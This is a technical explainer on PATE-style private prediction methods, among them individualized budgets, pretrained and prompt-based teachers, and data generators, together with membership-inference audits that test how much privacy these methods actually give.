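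Private-kNN's SVHN accuracy in the benchmark was 56% at ε = 1, while Zhu and colleagues reported 91.6% at ε = 0.5. Their private dataset had about 600,000 images, many more than the benchmark's. The check missing from the benchmark probably also contributed to the gap, since Zhu and colleagues used it to drop about half of their SVHN queries.

For Private-kNN on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues took their initial features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. Bao and Bindschaedler list the method's accuracy as 70.8% at ε = 2.92, compared with 81.6% at ε = 1.5 for private fine-tuning after pretraining on CIFAR-100. Private-kNN used a small three-layer network, which explains some of the difference.

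A later method, Ind-KNN, keeps a separate privacy account for each record. A record takes part in votes until it has used up its own budget. If a public example resembles many private records, each record contributes little to the answer and loses little privacy. *“Private Prediction Strikes Back!” Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter* (2023) reports that Ind-KNN consistently beat Private-kNN on four image and language tasks at epsilons from 0.5 to 2. Ind-KNN answers queries directly, so the budgets of records near popular queries limit how long it can run.

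### Letting some people accept less privacy

Ordinary PATE gives everyone the same epsilon, so it must be set low enough for the person who wants the most protection. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to give people different privacy budgets.

In weighting, the owner groups people with the same budget into the same teachers and multiplies each teacher's vote by a weight w. A record in that teacher can change two counts by w votes each, so its Rényi privacy loss per label is at most w²λ/σ². In upsampling, the owner copies a record into u different teachers. In the worst case, all u teachers switch their votes together, and the loss is u²λ/σ². The copies let the owner train more teachers with the same amount of data each, and the owner raises the noise in proportion to the number of teachers.

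If half the people accept ε = 0.69 and the other half ε = 2.08, giving them weights of 0.5 and 1.5 keeps the total number of votes the same. Each label then uses a quarter as much of the cautious half's privacy budget as before, so the owner can get about four times as many labels before that budget runs out. Each label uses 2.25 times as much of the other half's budget, which runs out at about the same point. In general, if every weight is proportional to the person's epsilon, the number of labels depends on the average epsilon instead of the smallest one.

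Mühl and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 250 teachers and σ = 40. Half of the records had a budget of 0.69, and the other half had the budget in the first column.

| Larger budget | Labels, upsampling | Labels, weighting | Student accuracy, weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (ordinary PATE) | 257 | 257 | 88.7% |
| 1.39 | 237 | 492 | 93.1% |
| 2.08 | 414 | 890 | 94.7% |
| 2.77 | 623 | 1,239 | 96.3% |

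The 890 labels are close to the calculated fourfold increase. Mühl and colleagues attribute them to weighting in the text and the table, but to upsampling in one figure. Upsampling did worse, and it produced fewer labels than ordinary PATE when the budgets differed least. The students are less accurate than the 2018 ones partly because Mühl and colleagues did not use virtual adversarial training. The budgets also depend on strong agreement among the teachers, since the first 257 labels would have an epsilon of nearly 3 under worst-case accounting.

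The extra labels are possible because the people with larger budgets accept weaker privacy. At their ε of 2.08, joining the dataset can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 8, whereas ordinary PATE would have limited that factor to 2 for everyone. The half with the smaller budget keeps the protection it asked for, but its records have less influence on the student.

That influence matters if the choice of budget is related to what the model predicts. On census records, Mühl and colleagues gave the larger budget only to high earners, who make up about a quarter of the data. With everyone at ε = 0.69, the student correctly classified 98.0% of low earners and 24.8% of high earners. Raising the budget to ε = 2.77 for every high earner changed those figures to 73.8% and 83.6%. A group whose members mostly insist on strong privacy could therefore get a model that works badly for them.

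Weighting suits hospitals that each train a teacher on their own patients' records, whereas upsampling requires them to pool those records. Either way, the owner needs informed consent. Mühl and colleagues suggest that people choose between levels such as "high" and "low", and that a regulator or ethics committee set the epsilon for each level. The method has no benefit if everybody wants ε = 0.1.

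### Teachers that start from a pretrained model

A pretrained model lets the owner train more teachers because each needs fewer private records. If the owner has N private records and each teacher needs r of them, the owner can train N/r teachers. The smallest workable epsilon is then proportional to r/N, by the ensemble-size formula. Cutting r from 100 to 10 therefore has about the same effect as collecting ten times as much private data.

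Here is the calculation for 2,000 private film reviews, which the teachers use to label public reviews as positive or negative. It assumes that 80% of the teachers agree, that noise may flip 5% of the labels, and that δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Private reviews per teacher | Teachers | ε for 100 labels | ε for 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 17 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

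A teacher trained from scratch on one review would be useless, so the result in the last row is possible only with a pretrained model.

However, pretraining has to suit the task. Zhu and colleagues also gave PATE's teachers the network pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed below 50% even with almost no noise. The pretraining data must also be safe to use. Epsilon covers only the records that the owner splits among the teachers, so if the private reviews were already in the pretraining data, the finished student could reveal them however much noise was added to the votes.

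### Language models with private prompts

A large language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any training. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) uses this in PromptPATE. The owner puts different private examples into different prompts for the same model, and each prompt acts as a teacher. To label a public text, the owner adds it to every prompt, collects the answers and takes a noisy vote. The owner leaves out texts on which too few teachers agree.

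The student is also a prompt, containing public texts with the labels that won the vote. In theory a single labelled text is enough, but in practice the owner obtains more labels, tries several prompts and keeps the one whose predictions best match the remaining labels. Testing and choosing prompts is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget.

PromptPATE can therefore have nearly as many teachers as there are private records, and its student needs far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) used the extreme case, in which each teacher was the model Mistral-7B with one private example in its prompt. The teachers classified the sentiment of sentences, the topics of articles and the types of questions.

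The teachers are less independent than ordinary ones because they all share one model. If that model misclassifies a certain kind of sarcasm, most of the teachers will too. Their agreement may also come mostly from the model's pretraining rather than the private data. An owner should compare the student with the same model given no private examples, which has an epsilon of zero for the private data. If the two are about equally accurate, the private records have added little to the student's accuracy.

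The owner saves the work of training but has to run the model once per teacher for every public text. Labelling 100 texts with 2,000 teachers takes 200,000 runs. The private examples also appear in the prompts in plain text, so a company that hosts the model could read them. The survey *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes PromptPATE with a model the owner runs locally, which avoids this problem.

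The survey also covers Prom-PATE, which adapts the approach to images, and SeqPATE, which trains a student to write text. In SeqPATE, a language model first generates artificial sentences from public data, and teachers trained on separate parts of the private text guide the student on those sentences. The student learns from the teachers' combined probabilities for the possible words instead of a single winning label.

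Generating text is much harder to protect than classifying it. If teachers voted on each next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, the ensemble-size formula would require about 70% more teachers than for ten classes with the same gap. The gap would usually be smaller, however, because several words can continue a sentence equally well. A 20-word sentence would also take 20 queries.

### Training a data generator

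G-PATE uses teachers to train a generator of synthetic records, which others can use to train any model. Each teacher learns to distinguish its own slice of the real data from the generator's output, and calculates how a synthetic record should change to look more real. G-PATE compresses these changes into a few numbers, rounds them, takes a noisy vote on each, and uses the results to update the generator. The data owner needs no public examples, which is the main advantage for medical records that resemble no public data. But every training step takes several votes, so a generator needs far more queries than a classifier. A generator that needs 10,000 votes requires about ten times as many teachers as a student that needs 100 labels, if epsilon and the relative gap stay the same. The method therefore suits owners with a lot of private data and no public data, but it worsens the harm from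 splitting a small dataset.

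## What privacy the lost accuracy buys

Epsilon limits what any attacker could learn, but real attackers usually learn less. Researchers estimate the difference by attacking private models and comparing the measured leakage with the limit epsilon sets.

### Membership inference against PATE students

The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. In their benchmark, Wei and colleagues gave the attacker similar data to practise on and scored each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

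The table shows the scores for attackers who could only query the small network. The last row gives the highest score that ε allows, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ.

| Dataset | No privacy | PATE, ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| SVHN | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
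| Highest score allowed | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tightening epsilon from 1,000 to 0.2 made no measurable difference. On SVHN the scores rose slightly as epsilon fell, probably by chance. Wei and colleagues counted every score below 0.5 as 0.5, so the averages are a little too high. Across the other networks, PATE's scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, and attackers who could inspect the student's internals did no better.

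Wei and colleagues rank PATE and Private-kNN among the most resistant to attack of the twelve methods they compare, along with two that train on synthetic data. They attribute this to the fact that the attacked models never use the private records directly. DP-SGD was nearly as resistant, with attack scores on CIFAR-10 rising to only 0.53 at ε = 1,000.

These results are weaker evidence for PATE than they look, because many of the students had learned very little. On CIFAR-10 most were close to chance accuracy, so they had little to leak. On MNIST some students were accurate, but attacks failed even against models trained without privacy. The most informative case is Fashion-MNIST at ε = 100, where the small student was 63% accurate. The attack scored 0.52 on it and only 0.54 on the non-private model, so there was little leakage to detect even without PATE.

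A model can also resist these attacks without any privacy guarantee. Wei and colleagues trained the small network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD's clipping but not its noise, which leaves epsilon unlimited. The attack score fell from 0.78 to 0.52, about the same as with noise at ε = 100. They suspect that clipping reduces overfitting, which the attack exploits.

### Audits of the stated epsilon

An audit turns attack results into a lower limit on epsilon. If an attacker correctly detects a record with probability TPR and raises a false alarm with probability FPR, the definition of differential privacy requires

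ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack detects 5% of members with a 1% false alarm rate, epsilon is at least 1.6. The privacy accounting gives an upper limit, so the true value lies between 1.6 and that limit.

*Auditing Private Prediction* applies this idea to PATE, using Rényi privacy losses because they add up exactly over queries. The audit used 250 teachers with σ = 40 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 200 teachers with σ = 25 on CIFAR-10. At these settings, a single label leaks very little information. In a tied two-class vote, switching one teacher's vote at σ = 40 raises the probability of the new label from 50% to 51.4%. The auditors needed about 100 million simulated votes per query to measure effects this small, so they trained a limited number of teachers and modelled the remaining votes statistically.

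They tested three kinds of attacker:

- One adds an ordinary record to the training data and queries that same example repeatedly.
- One does the same with a deliberately mislabelled record.
- One adds a mislabelled record but can only use ordinary test examples as queries.

For PATE, the mislabelled record leaked more than the ordinary one when the attacker could repeat the query. With ordinary queries, the leakage was negligible, which is the most relevant result for a released student because it learns from ordinary public examples. The auditors warn that a better attack might find one record that changes a teacher's votes on many examples. They searched for such records and found none that worked better than simple mislabelling.

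PATE leaked less than two related methods in the same audit. CaPC, a version for separate institutions, keeps each party's records in a fixed slice, and PromptPATE puts one private example in each prompt. PATE assigns records to slices at random, and adding a record often leaves its teacher's vote unchanged. If the record changes the vote on a given example in one training run out of ten, the probability of each label shifts by a tenth as much as in the worst case. The Rényi privacy loss depends on the square of that shift, so it is about a hundredth as large. In PromptPATE, a single example can change its teacher's vote every time, so the measured leakage came close to the maximum possible.

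Part of the gap comes from loose accounting. The auditors calculated the exact privacy loss for the tallies they tested, and it was lower than the data-dependent bound from 2018 in every comparison. For the tied two-class vote, the exact loss is only about 64% of the worst-case bound, and using it would lower a small total epsilon by about 20%. An owner can't publish the exact figure as a guarantee, though, because a guarantee has to cover every possible pair of neighbouring tallies, and the auditors found no practical way to check them all.

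Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, found a similar gap when only the labels were private, as in online advertising, where the network knows a user's profile but not whether the user bought anything. In this setting PATE needs no separate public data, because the private records can serve as public examples once their labels are removed. They planted images with false labels in the training data and measured how well an attacker could guess those labels from the finished model. In some settings PATE leaked significantly less than ALIBI, their other method, which adds Laplace noise to every label. PATE's proven guarantee was still much weaker, so a smaller epsilon can reflect a better proof rather than a more private method.

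### Audits from 2025

More recent audits of language models with private examples in their prompts have measured leakage much closer to the stated epsilon. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) examined four such systems. In one, which works much like PromptPATE, separate prompts vote on a label and Gaussian noise is added to the counts. The auditors used queries whose answers depended on whether a target example was present. They ran the model 10,000 times without noise, then simulated 400,000 noisy results from those outputs. The resulting estimates closely matched the theoretical guarantees.

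Xia and colleagues also found two cases in which the leakage exceeded the stated limit. One came from a textbook formula for Gaussian noise that is proved only for ε below 1 and can set the noise too low at large budgets. The RDP accounting for GNMax does not use that formula. In the other case, a system that averages numerical representations of text mistakenly added too little noise when the owner did not split the examples.

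*ContextLeak* (2025) reports that measured privacy loss rose steadily with the stated epsilon across several models, datasets and private prompting methods, unlike in the image benchmark. These audits cover prompts instead of trained teachers, and the attacker controls the queries. The results suggest that the benchmark's flat scores are partly due to weak attacks on poorly trained students.

### What repeated answers reveal about the votes

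PATE keeps its vote counts secret, but they can leak through its answers. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who gets many answers about the same example can estimate how the teachers voted.

Noise lets an attacker learn more about the vote tally by repeating a query. Without it, PATE gives the same answer every time, which reveals only the winning class. Noise makes other classes win sometimes, and those with more votes win more often, so more noise can reveal more of the tally. In the worked vote at σ = 35, almost every answer is the leading class, so an attacker learns little about the other nine. At σ = 137, the other classes come up often enough to compare. The effect reverses when the noise is so large that the answers are close to random.

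The tally can be sensitive because it shows how much the teachers disagree. Teachers often disagree about members of a small minority because each teacher sees few examples of them and tends to learn something different. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers to predict income from census records after removing the columns on education. The teachers still agreed less about people with doctorates, who made up about 1% of the data. Low agreement was therefore a sign, though an unreliable one, that someone had a doctorate.

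None of this breaks differential privacy, which limits how much adding, removing or changing one training record can affect the output. The teachers would still disagree about people with doctorates if the owner left out any single record. Also, the person exposed is the one described in the query, who may not be in the training data.

The noise formula shows how a tally can leak while individual records stay protected. Suppose PATE published every noisy count, which would reveal more than its labels do. Under worst-case accounting with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who averaged all the permitted answers about one example could estimate each count with a standard deviation of about 7 votes. The attacker could tell 170 votes from 20, but could not detect that one teacher had changed its vote. The standard deviation is about 68 votes at ε = 0.1 and about one vote at ε = 8.

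Limits on queries help only partly. When the teachers agree, data-dependent accounting assigns a low privacy loss to each answer, so the budget can allow many repetitions of the same query. Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between the privacy loss of the answers and how well those answers revealed the votes. A fixed cap low enough to prevent the leak would also block ordinary users who need labels to train a student. The owner could store each answer and return it if the query is repeated, which would also limit the leakage from repeated queries in the 2024 audit. But slightly altered queries could get around this defence, and it does not work in systems that hide queries from the owner.

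In a 2024 thesis, also titled *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, Wang found that the leak becomes much worse when the attacker controls some of the teachers, which could happen if many institutions each supply one. An owner who releases only the student model avoids most of these problems, because they choose the queries and normally submit each public example only once.

### Does the measured leakage justify a larger epsilon?

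These results could mean that a worst-case epsilon overstates the practical risk, and that owners give up accuracy for very little protection. With the small network on Fashion-MNIST, lowering ε from 4 to 0.2 cut the PATE student's accuracy from 49% to 18%, while the attack score stayed at 0.50. The 2024 audit also found negligible leakage through ordinary queries. On this evidence, an owner who releases only a student and is mainly concerned about an outsider with standard tools could reasonably accept a larger epsilon.

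The opposing argument is that attacks give only a lower bound on the risk. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work, and the owner cannot recall a published student model when someone invents a better attack. In the 2025 audits, measured leakage came close to the limit once the queries suited the target, so the result depends heavily on the attacker.

An average score can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 2% of the training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which looks harmless, but in a dataset of 10,000 patients it would expose 200 of them. Even with an AUC that rounds to 0.50, nearly 100 patients could be exposed. People with unusual records are the most likely to be exposed, and the benchmark's averages do not show results for them separately.

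The guarantee and the attack results differ most at moderate budgets. At ε = 4 the guarantee allows an attack score of 0.98, so an owner who considers that student safe is relying on the attack results. At ε = 0.2 no attack, tried or untried, can average more than about 0.55. Moving from the larger budget to the smaller one gives up accuracy for that certainty, which matters more for medical records than for photographs of clothing.

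*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) proposes a guarantee stated as an attacker's highest possible success rate, for up to a million queries. The method limits how much the released answers reveal about the secret choice of training records, measured as mutual information. It works with any training algorithm whose random seeds the owner fixes in advance. But its protection depends on the attacker not knowing which records the owner drew at random, whereas differential privacy still protects a person when the attacker knows every other record.
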